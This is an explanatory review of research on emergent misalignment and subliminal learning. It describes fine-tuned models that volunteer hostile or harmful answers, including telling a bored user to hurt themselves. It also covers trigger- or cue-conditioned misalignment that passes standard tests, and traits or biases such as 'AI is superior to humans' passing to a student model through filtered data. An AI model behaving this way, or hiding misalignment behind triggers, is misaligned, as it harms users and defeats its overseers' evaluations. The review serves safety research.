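Before publishing *Emergent Misalignment*, the team surveyed experts, and the responses showed that the result was highly unexpected. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter said that fine-tuning through OpenAI's service usually preserves a model's abilities outside the training data, so he would have expected normal answers to normal questions. A colleague of the team added that some spread was to be expected, but that if models usually generalized this widely, somebody would have seen it before.

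*Nature*'s referees disagreed about how surprising the result was. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, the first referee called the step from insecure code to hostility toward humans very surprising. The second argued that it is no surprise a narrow dataset can switch off refusal everywhere, because Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. The referee made this argument after seeing the result, but the team had already tested one of its consequences. If lost refusals were the whole explanation, a model trained only to stop refusing should turn hostile too.

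### The control experiments

The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on several other datasets, each of which tests a simpler explanation.

| Fine-tuning data | Answers to unrelated questions | Explanation this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Same requests, secure code | Not misaligned | Any fine-tuning on code weakens alignment |
| Same insecure code, but the user asks for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class | Not misaligned in the main tests | Insecure code is enough by itself |
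| Harmful requests that the model accepts | Not misaligned in the main tests | The model has only lost its refusals |
| Insecure code only when a trigger is present | Misaligned only with the trigger | Fine-tuning damages the model in the same way everywhere |

The third control addresses the second referee's point. The model trained to accept harmful requests became much more willing to help with them but still gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model usually continued to refuse harmful requests, yet it volunteered harmful answers to harmless ones.

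The security-class control was the most informative at the time. Its training data contained the same answers as the insecure dataset, so the code could not explain the difference. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intention behind the code also matters. The second referee warned against this reading, because a clearly benign request might provide a strong context that limits how far the effects of training spread, without the model "perceiving" intentions. Experiments in 2026 gave the referee's caution some support.

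The trigger experiment has a practical implication. Someone who tested the model without knowing the trigger would find nothing wrong with it.

Putting insecure code in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it produced no misalignment. But the prompt had room for only 256 examples, and fine-tuning on 500 had not been enough either, so this result doesn't show that the effect requires changing the weights.

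### Numbers, bad advice and one small matrix

One obvious question was whether the effect was peculiar to code. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a model on the 14,927 sequences, many of which contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. That model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the test questions followed the format of the training data. Models trained on numbers from an ordinary GPT-4o, or from one told to be helpful, gave practically none. (Whether a trait can pass through numbers without any such associations is the question behind subliminal learning.)

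Another problem was that the effect was weak and messy in models that outsiders could examine. The insecure-code version of Qwen-Coder gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time and incoherent ones about a third of the time. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. According to the *Peer Review File*, this raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 40%, and more than 95% of answers were coherent. About 90% of the misaligned answers from the model trained on sports advice had nothing to do with sport.

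Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models from three companies, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. It appeared both with LoRA and with fine-tuning of all the weights, so it can't be a side effect of LoRA's restrictions. They also reduced the change to a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the product of two vectors, in one layer. This still produced misaligned answers up to 21.5% of the time. So small an addition could hardly hold separate lessons about crime, politics and medicine, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts something the model already has.

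### Why training favors a broad change

Training was meant to teach the model only bad code or bad advice, and one possibility was that broader misalignment emerged in a late transition like the one in grokking. Betley and colleagues checked a Qwen model every ten training steps and found that the versions trained on insecure and secure code began to diverge after about 40 steps. Misalignment then grew steadily. Unlike in grokking, removing weight decay made no difference, and additional passes through the data did not increase misalignment. The model was still improving at its coding task as misalignment grew, so stopping early would not have let it learn the task without becoming misaligned.

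When the first paper appeared, one of its co-authors suggested that broad misalignment might be a simpler solution than misalignment only in code. Soligo and colleagues later found evidence for this. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarizes their result as showing that a generally misaligned solution consistently reaches a lower loss on the narrow training data than a narrow solution does. Training would then tend to find the general solution even though nobody asked for it.

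A model with two weights shows how this could work. Suppose the harmfulness of an answer is

$$h = a\,g + c\,n$$

where $g$ is a general tendency to do harm, $n$ is a tendency that applies only to code, and $c$ is 1 for coding requests and 0 for unrelated questions. The constant $a$ measures how strongly the existing network responds to a change in the general tendency. Both weights start at zero, and training on code alone pushes $h$ toward 1. Since each step changes the two weights in the ratio $a$ to 1, training ends at

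$$g=\frac{a}{a^2+1}, \qquad n=\frac{1}{a^2+1}$$

The harmfulness of answers to unrelated questions is then $a^2/(a^2+1)$. This is 0.5 if $a=1$ and 0.8 if $a=2$, although no training example concerned such questions. A purely narrow solution ($g=0$, $n=1$) would fit the data equally well, but if $a=2$, its squared weight is four times that of a purely general solution. Varma and colleagues call this kind of advantage efficiency.

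The example also implies a remedy, which is to include harmless answers to unrelated questions in the training data. Then $g$ has to return to zero, and $n$ rises to 1 to keep the code insecure. But a question that resembles a coding request, with $c=0.5$, will still get an answer with harmfulness 0.5.

The model doesn't explain why $a$ should be large for harmfulness in a real network. For that, researchers have looked inside.

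### Persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that fine-tuning on bad data had strengthened. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few features out of a very large set. People can try to label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. The most important one was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships. The next four related to sarcastic advice, satire, sarcasm in fiction and descriptions of what not to do.

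If these features cause the misalignment, changing them should change the behavior. Researchers can test this without any training by adding a multiple of the feature's direction $v$ to the activations $x$ as the model works:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The *Peer Review File* reports that, as expected, the model became more misaligned with positive $\alpha$ and less misaligned with negative $\alpha$. This is much better evidence than the labels alone, because it shows that the features can control the behavior. But the experiment does not fully support the word "persona". Four of the five strongest features concern sarcasm, satire or bad examples, and treating them as a character takes some interpretation.

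Other teams found similar directions by simpler means. Chen and colleagues subtracted a model's activations when it was instructed to be kind from its activations when it was instructed to be evil. Soligo and colleagues compared activations within misaligned models and found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had very similar misalignment directions. Removing the direction reduced the misalignment.

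Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether there is one such direction for all datasets. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the open model Olmo, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, as Soligo and colleagues' account implies, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment, while removing the insecure-code direction significantly increased it. Models may therefore produce similar behavior through different internal mechanisms, much as Zhong and colleagues' networks did for addition.

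### Roles and intentions

According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the best current explanation is that models infer a malicious intention behind the training data and carry it over to other contexts. A related hypothesis is that fine-tuning data imply a role, such as an assistant who deceives users, and that this role competes with the model's earlier one whenever the model answers. This would explain why the same question sometimes gets a normal answer and sometimes a hostile one.

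If roles matter, the model's label in a conversation should matter too. Betley and colleagues tested this on a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. After they trained it on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 58.2% of the time when the speakers were labeled "User" and "Assistant", but only 5.6% when they were labeled "User_1" and "User_2". After training on secure code, the rates were 2.6% and 1.6%. The label made a large difference only after training on insecure code, which is good evidence for some version of the role hypothesis.

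Results on base models also ruled out the popular alternative explanation that the effect depends on the safety training companies give their assistants. Martin Randall, a reader, had predicted in the discussion of *Emergent Misalignment* that the effect would be stronger in models with more training to be helpful, harmless and honest. But Betley and colleagues found that a base model gave misaligned answers more often than its safety-trained counterpart, and Wang and colleagues likewise found more misalignment in versions of OpenAI's o3-mini without safety training. The base-model test, however, put each question inside web code, because the base model answered everything with code. The second referee objected that this was too close to the training data. Betley and colleagues replied that many of the misaligned answers, such as telling a bored user to hurt themselves, had nothing to do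 with security flaws.

Two other results fit the hypothesis less well. One version of it implies that obviously wrong training data should cause more misalignment than subtly wrong data, because obvious errors conflict more with the model's earlier role. But Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment with subtle errors. Woodruff's dataset, in which the model expresses unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also causes emergent misalignment, even though a malicious intention is hard to find in it.

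### Misalignment that needs a cue

The hypothesis also predicts that the effect will disappear if the training data present the bad behavior as acceptable. Researchers do this with inoculation prompts, which add permission for the behavior to the training requests, such as a statement that cheating on a coding task is allowed. This works on the usual test questions, and so does adding harmless examples to the data or training on them afterward.

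Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that all three remedies can hide the problem without removing it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the eight standard questions, with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data.

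| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, Python cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, Python cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, models showed some misalignment if the question contained a cue from that data. The same happened when models were trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples. In both cases, a model could pass the standard tests and still fail when the cue was present.

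The cue can also be a topic instead of a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the total, contained poison, and the rest were safe. The model never gave a misaligned answer to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but when they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. These answers were worse than anything in the training data, so the model had still generalized from poisoned recipes to other kinds of harm, but only in contexts related to the sea.

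These results match the two-weight example, in which harmless data cancel the general tendency and leave the narrow one. They also explain the trigger experiment, where the secure code in the training data led the model to behave normally unless the trigger was present.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the data from the security-class control and found significant misalignment when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. The first paper had found none because its main questions lacked this cue. In models trained with an inoculation prompt, the prompt itself could also bring back the misalignment, and so could statements of similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. If the model responded only to the intention a statement expresses, statements with the opposite meaning should not have this effect, so it seems to respond at least partly to superficial similarity.

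The remedies still help, since misalignment was less frequent even when the cue was present. After inoculation, less misalignment remained when the model had written its own training answers or when the answers included reasoning. These conditions are closer to those in which Anthropic has used inoculation prompts to train its production models. Anthropic researchers had already found that cheating on coding tasks during training could lead to broader misalignment, so the problem can arise without deliberately harmful datasets.

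### Distance from the training data

If similarity to the training data determines where the misalignment appears, researchers should be able to predict where it will appear before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues took 822 real user requests that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They recorded the original model's activations on these requests and on the requests in the planned training data. They then measured how far the activations for each user request were from the average for the training requests.

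After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to requests that were closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of models and datasets, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. The correlation was only −0.07 for the original models, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning. Models that Li and colleagues had only instructed to be evil didn't show the pattern either, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to an evil persona.

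They also changed the format of the data while keeping the content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code. These changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. This helps explain why Turner and colleagues got so much more misalignment from bad advice than others had from code. Most of the standard test questions ask for advice or opinions, so the advice datasets were much closer to the test than code was.

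The correlation overstates how well one can predict the answer to a single request. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 requests before calculating the correlation, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer that gave the best result, though many other layers showed the pattern too. In three of the four datasets, requests close to the training data were also more open-ended, which could itself make harmful answers more likely. Ratings from the GPT-5.4 judge correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.60).

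A more basic limit is that distance can predict where misalignment will appear once a dataset causes it, but not whether a dataset will cause it. The secure and insecure datasets of Betley and colleagues contain the same requests, so every test question is equally far from both, yet only the insecure dataset causes misalignment.

### Disputes over the measurements

The second *Nature* referee thought eight selected questions and 48 others were too few, and noted that every model except GPT-4o scored around 3% or less on the wider set. In the *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues replied that their main claim was the existence of the effect, and that its size varies with the model and the question. They added results for GPT-4.1, which had much higher rates on the wider set, and showed that the effect also occurs at lower temperatures, where the choice of words is less random. They also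 pointed to two larger benchmarks and to Turner and colleagues' open models.

This is good evidence against the objection that the effect is an accident of eight questions, but it is less useful for comparing models, because a rate can rise for several reasons. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports fine-tuning a small Qwen model on harmless datasets and then applying the standard scoring. A model trained on fiction answered serious questions with stories, and one trained on database queries answered with database queries. The judge counted many of these answers as misaligned. Instructing the judge to ignore such spillover from the training topic lowered the rates.

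Betley replied in the discussion that reading the answers by hand is enough to establish that the effect exists, but he agreed that comparisons between models must rule out spillover as the cause of a higher rate. By this standard, some published differences between datasets are uncertain, since a model trained on financial advice can score higher by giving risky financial advice when asked an open question.

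Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that the standard method can count a loss of ability as misalignment. They measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately across eight open models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. A single rate may therefore combine several effects with different causes.

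Some reported cures were also partly artifacts. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in answer length between the two datasets. After matching the lengths, the researchers could again misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

The referee also disliked the name and proposed "narrow-to-wide misalignment". Betley and colleagues defended "emergent" by noting that machine learning researchers use it for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The effect does tend to grow with model size, but Turner and colleagues found it in a model with only half a billion parameters, so the name fits poorly by that definition. The referee's proposal describes the original experiment better, although conditional misalignment can be fairly narrow.

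### What is no longer surprising

The spread of misalignment beyond code is now much less puzzling. Nothing in the 6,000 examples discouraged hostile answers to other questions, and a broad change to the model fit the examples more easily than a narrow one. Researchers can also roughly predict where misalignment will appear, and they have confirmed their predictions by changing the data, the format and the wording of the questions. The original expectation that fine-tuning would leave other behavior alone generalized from datasets that created little pressure to change it.

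The link between insecure code and hostility remains largely unexplained. A model trained on flawed code might have become careless at programming but stayed pleasant otherwise. Persona features show that some models connect different kinds of bad behavior internally, but not which texts they learned this connection from. Betley and colleagues agreed with the second referee that it was important to trace the effect to the original training data, but left this for future work. Until someone does this, researchers will have to find out whether a new dataset causes misalignment by fine-tuning a model on it and testing the model with questions that resemble the data.

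## Subliminal learning

Betley and colleagues showed that misalignment can pass between models through lists of numbers, but many of those numbers had bad associations. Cloud, Le and colleagues, including Betley, then tested traits with no obvious connection to numbers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), they told a language model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model often named the same animal as its favorite. The researchers called this subliminal learning and proved a theorem that explains why imitating a model can also transfer its other traits. The theorem doesn't explain why the effect can be so large. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism and about whether the effect is an artifact of LoRA.

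### Learning a preference from numbers

Researchers call the model that writes the data the teacher and the model that trains on it the student. The experiment has five steps, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. Researchers give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, such as "You love cats."
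2. They ask the teacher to continue short sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining lists without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal in many different wordings.

This is a form of distillation. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the usual assumption is that distillation passes on knowledge mainly through outputs relevant to the task. If so, the filtered lists could teach a student only how to continue lists. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, see the clearest precedent in an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a second network learned to recognize cats from slightly altered pictures of dogs.

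Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When Nief and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with 10,000 lists, the share of answers that mentioned cats rose from 9.5% to 39.0%. *It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, reports a rate of 60% for owls in GPT-4.1 nano. Because training on any numbers might change a model's answers, careful researchers also train a control student on lists from a teacher without the special prompt.

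Cloud and colleagues also found that transfer through numbers largely requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Feng, Springer and colleagues tested this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), using a million lists from a Qwen teacher told to love cats. Qwen students named cats in 57 to 80% of their answers. Students based on Meta's Llama did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. If the lists contained hints about cats that any model could use, the Llama students should have learned much more from them.

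### A digit classifier trained on noise

The same effect occurs in a network small enough to analyze. Given an image of a handwritten digit, the network produces a score for each of the ten digits and a few extra outputs that mean nothing. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to classify digits using only the ten scores. The extra outputs changed as well, because they depend on the same hidden layers. They then trained a student with the teacher's starting weights to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit, a label or the teacher's ten scores, but it learned to classify real digits much better than chance.

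Li and colleagues repeated this experiment and found no transfer unless the teacher and student shared starting weights. Transfer improved with the number of extra outputs, since each one gives the student another measurement of the hidden layers. Random noise worked better than real images, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise activating the hidden layers more broadly.

This version involves no language, no system prompt and no LoRA, so none of these can be essential to subliminal learning in general.

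### Why imitation can transfer a trait

The theorem of Cloud and colleagues explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and student both start from the weights $\theta_0$, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the table of slopes that shows how much each imitated output changes when each weight rises slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

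$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To compare the two changes, one multiplies their matching entries and adds the products. This inner product is positive if the changes point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. Here it is

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\Delta_T^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

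A squared length can't be negative, so the imitation step can't move the student away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs the researchers use, including noise. If the teacher's change $\Delta_T$ was one small step directly down the slope of a loss $\mathcal{L}$, then to a first approximation the student's step can't raise $\mathcal{L}$, even if $\mathcal{L}$ measures performance on a task the student has never seen.

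An example with two weights shows why the shared start matters. Suppose both models start at (0, 0), the teacher moves to (3, 4), and the imitated output equals the first weight. The student's step is then $(3\eta, 0)$, and its inner product with the teacher's change, (3, 4), is $9\eta$. If the student instead starts at (5, 0), imitation lowers its first weight toward 3, so its step is $(-2\eta, 0)$ and the inner product is $-6\eta$. The negative sign means that the student moves against the teacher's change, even though it imitates the teacher just as faithfully as before.

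### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives the sign of the inner product but puts no useful lower limit on its size. If the data exposed only one random direction among 7 billion weights, the cosine similarity between the two changes would typically be about 0.00001. The theorem would still hold, but the transfer would be too small to notice. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a student to name cats in 39% of its answers.

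It also covers only one small step of plain gradient descent. Real students take hundreds of steps or more, usually with Adam, a training method that rescales each weight's step separately. After this rescaling, the inner product is no longer a squared length and could in principle be negative. Li and colleagues argue that part of the helpful structure survives over many steps but competes with other influences.

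The main experiment doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions either. A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so $\Delta_T$ is zero. Cloud and colleagues also found transfer from teachers whose preference came from fine-tuning, which is closer to the case the theorem covers.

Finally, the students in the main experiment are trained only on the numbers the teacher sampled, not on its probabilities for all the alternatives. Suppose that at one position in every list, a teacher told to love cats writes 7 with a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. A single list would reveal almost nothing, but in 10,000 lists, 7 would appear there about 5,200 times rather than 5,000, a difference of four standard deviations. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as a noisy inverse problem, in which the student has to infer the cause of such faint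 effects. An error that is barely noticeable in a single training step can dominate the final result, so experiments have usually needed tens of thousands of lists.

### Entangled and divergent tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. Zur and colleagues proposed that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. A model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens but represents its next prediction with only a few thousand values, so the tokens have to share directions, as features do in the superposition account of adversarial examples.

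In simplified form, a token $t$ gets the score $h\cdot u_t$, where $h$ is the model's final activation and $u_t$ is the token's own direction. Moving $h$ a distance $\epsilon$ along the direction of "owl" changes the score of "087" by

$$\epsilon\,u_{\text{owl}}\cdot u_{087}$$

Moving it the same distance along the direction of "087" changes the score of "owl" by the same amount. On this account, a teacher told to love owls writes "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" also becomes more likely to say "owl".

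Zur and colleagues tested this without any fine-tuning. When they told Qwen that it loved the number 23, the rate at which it named cats rose from 1% to 90%. The same approach worked for 12 of 18 animals, and entangled numbers usually appeared more often in the lists for their own animal. But when they prevented the teacher from writing improbable tokens, the rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano fell only from 60% to about 28%. They concluded that such tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it.

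*Was it owl a dream*, a report on one night's work, looked for entanglement inside a small Llama model. The animals' scores rose through the layers, but the scores of the supposedly entangled numbers stayed almost flat. Its author suspects that Zur and colleagues had merely picked the highest values from random variation, but calls the work inconclusive. The result is also weak evidence because the usual experiment hardly works in Llama models, so the mechanism may be absent there.

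*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) provided stronger evidence against entanglement. Students still acquired the preference when they trained only on tokens that weren't entangled, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to divergent tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. The effect disappeared when they excluded these positions from training.

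It makes sense that the signal is in the tokens on which teachers would differ, because a token that every teacher would write gives no clue to which teacher wrote it. But knowing which tokens matter doesn't explain why a student that learns them comes to prefer cats, when it could learn only a slightly different distribution of digits.

### A direction in the activations

Blank and colleagues searched the activations for the missing step. They computed a steering vector by averaging the difference between the teacher's activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. Wang and colleagues had added similar vectors to a model's activations to test persona features. After training, the student's activations had shifted in nearly the same direction as the teacher's steering vector.

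They then removed the direction from the teacher but left the system prompt in place, and the resulting lists transferred almost none of the preference. When they added the direction to a teacher without the prompt, its lists did transfer the preference. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the new behavior. A single direction therefore accounts for most of the effect.

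This helps apply the theorem to a teacher that has only a prompt. Adding a fixed vector to the activations has the same effect as changing a bias in the network, so the steering vector can take the place of $\Delta_T$. It also suggests why preferences rarely transfer through numbers between different base models. Two models may represent a love of cats with directions that have different side effects on the numbers they write. In one test, adding OLMo's directions made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen.

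Morgulis and Hewitt gave the teacher its preference with a steering vector instead of a system prompt. The preference passed to students based on Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Phi, whereas prompting the teacher worked only for Qwen. They also froze a student and trained a single new vector on the teacher's number lists. The new vector closely matched the original, and descriptions based on it often identified the teacher's bias, even for a phrase such as "AI is superior to humans". The numbers must therefore contain precise information about the original vector, although this recovery failed in early tests with prompted teachers.

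Some apparent cases of subliminal learning have a simpler explanation. In what Draganov and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher answers ordinary questions, and a filter is meant to remove any sign of its preference. Training on these answers can still pass the preference to a different base model. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 answers from a teacher that favored Catholicism. A stricter filter roughly halved the transfer at the lowest LoRA rank. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanist* that training a student on filtered laboratory advice from an unsafe teacher raised the student's rate of unsafe answers from 20.3% to 48.6%. That filter may also have missed signs of the teacher's behavior.

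### Rank and full fine-tuning

Most of these experiments used LoRA. If $W_0$ is a grid of original weights, and $B$ and $A$ are LoRA's two thin matrices, the fine-tuned weights are

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices and limits how many independent directions the change can have. The constant $\alpha$ controls the size of the change. Cloud and colleagues had used rank 8 for the open models. Nief and colleagues varied the rank, with $\alpha = r$ and the same learning rate throughout. The table shows the percentage of Qwen's answers that mentioned the teacher's animal.

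| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

For each animal, transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank, a pattern Nief and colleagues describe as an inverted U. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. On their account, a student can learn the teacher's digit patterns directly, but at certain ranks it instead finds a solution entangled with the preference.

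The results also explain some earlier failures. A preference for eagles did not transfer in Cloud and colleagues' Qwen experiments, and the effect is much weaker at rank 8 than at rank 128.

### One word in the system prompt

Qwen comes with a default system prompt that identifies it as "Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". Students are normally trained and tested with this prompt. Nief and colleagues changed it at each stage, either leaving it empty or replacing it with a similar prompt that names ChatGPT and OpenAI. The table gives the results for wolves at rank 32, in percent.

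| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

With the Qwen prompt in both training and testing, the rate was 50.4%, compared with 8.9% before training. When students trained with the Qwen prompt were tested with an empty one, the rate was only 12.9%. Even this small increase may not be due to subliminal learning, because students trained with the ChatGPT prompt scored almost the same when tested with an empty prompt. The model may mention wolves more often without a system prompt.

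Nief and colleagues then located the effect by switching the LoRA adapter on for some tokens and off for others while the student answered. They recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles with the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. Almost none of it remained when the adapter was on everywhere except that word. They narrowed the effect further to the feedforward networks in the first half of the layers.

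Because "Qwen" appears in every training example, a change to how the model processes that word can affect every list. When Nief and colleagues trained students with an empty system prompt, the effect depended instead on the markers between conversation turns, which are also the same in every example. Training without these markers removed the effect.

In another test, they copied activations from a student with the preference into an untrained model that had the ChatGPT prompt. The preference appeared even when they pasted the activations at other words, but not at the last token before the answer. The word "Qwen" therefore seems to trigger a signal that later layers have to carry to the answer.

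A matching prompt doesn't guarantee transfer. When both stages used the ChatGPT prompt, the student never acquired the preference for owls at any rank tested. Nief and colleagues also suggest that the prompt usually needs to name something, because meaningless text tended to produce weak effects. But their results for eagles don't fit this well, since a pure gibberish prompt gave a rate of 46.2% at rank 32, more than twice the rate with the Qwen prompt.

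### A different learning rate and more data

Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U, but it disappeared when they chose a separate learning rate for each rank. A rank-256 adapter is a sum of 256 simple pieces and a rank-1 adapter has a single piece, so at the same learning rate the smaller adapter generally changes the model less. With the higher learning rates that the low ranks needed, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose.

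Full fine-tuning also worked once there was enough data. With 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student only 3%. With 500,000 different lists, transfer was strong at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times was much less effective at high ranks. Feng and colleagues explain this the way Varma and colleagues explained grokking, arguing that each new example makes memorizing harder but repeated examples don't.

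They propose that regularization strengthens the effect because a preference for an animal is a simple change to the model. To test this, they added a penalty on the weights of high-rank adapters. With 10,000 lists and rank 128, the student never named cats without the penalty, but named them in 78% of its answers with it. This is good evidence that low rank had mattered as a form of regularization, and that LoRA itself is not essential.

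More complex traits seem to need more than one direction. Feng and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. This habit transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and didn't transfer at all with full fine-tuning. In the digit classifier, accuracy kept rising up to about rank 16 with enough noise images.

However, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer. When they instead chose the rate at which the model best predicted new lists, as an engineer normally would, transfer still fell with rank for cats and dolphins, but there was little transfer at any rank for owls and dogs. So the effect can occur at every rank, but ordinary tuning won't necessarily produce it.

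Feng and colleagues' results also weaken two claims by Blank and colleagues. The first is that plain gradient descent doesn't transfer a preference, but it did when Feng and colleagues used 100,000 different lists. The second is that preferences for animals whose steering vectors don't change Qwen's answers don't transfer. Frogs and rabbits were among these animals, yet preferences for both transferred with a rank-1 adapter and a narrow range of learning rates. The strength of steering may therefore predict how easily a preference transfers, but not whether it can.

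### Whether "artifact" is the right word

Cloud and colleagues concluded from their experiment that a model can acquire a trait from another model's data even when the data have no visible connection with the trait. The effect had already appeared without LoRA in the digit classifier, and Feng and colleagues, and Morgulis and Hewitt, have now shown it in fully fine-tuned language models. The effect as a whole is therefore not an artifact of the experimental setup, although the inverted U is, because it came from using one learning rate for every rank.

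Nief and colleagues could not have settled the question for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the models in which the effect was most consistent, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them. Outsiders therefore can't vary the rank or switch an adapter off at one word. In open models, the effect is not always weak or fragile. Nief and colleagues' wolf students reached 97.9% at rank 8 with the ChatGPT prompt in both stages.

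Their finding about the system prompt is still important, and the replies don't test it. Feng and colleagues used Qwen's default prompt in both training and testing, so they measured the effect under conditions that favor it. As with conditional misalignment, someone who trains a model with one prompt and tests it with another could wrongly conclude that it learned nothing from its teacher.

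## Surprises that come from the score, the test data or the measuring tool

The dispute over adapter rank in subliminal learning was about whether an effect came from the models or from how researchers had trained them. Researchers can also be misled by how they measure a model. A scoring rule can make gradual progress look sudden. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, useless training can look effective. Some tools for explaining networks give convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing. All three problems have produced well-known surprises, which fairly simple controls at least partly explained.

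### Sudden abilities in larger models

As language models grow, they get better at predicting text, and Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that the loss follows a smooth curve across more than seven orders of magnitude. But they also collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

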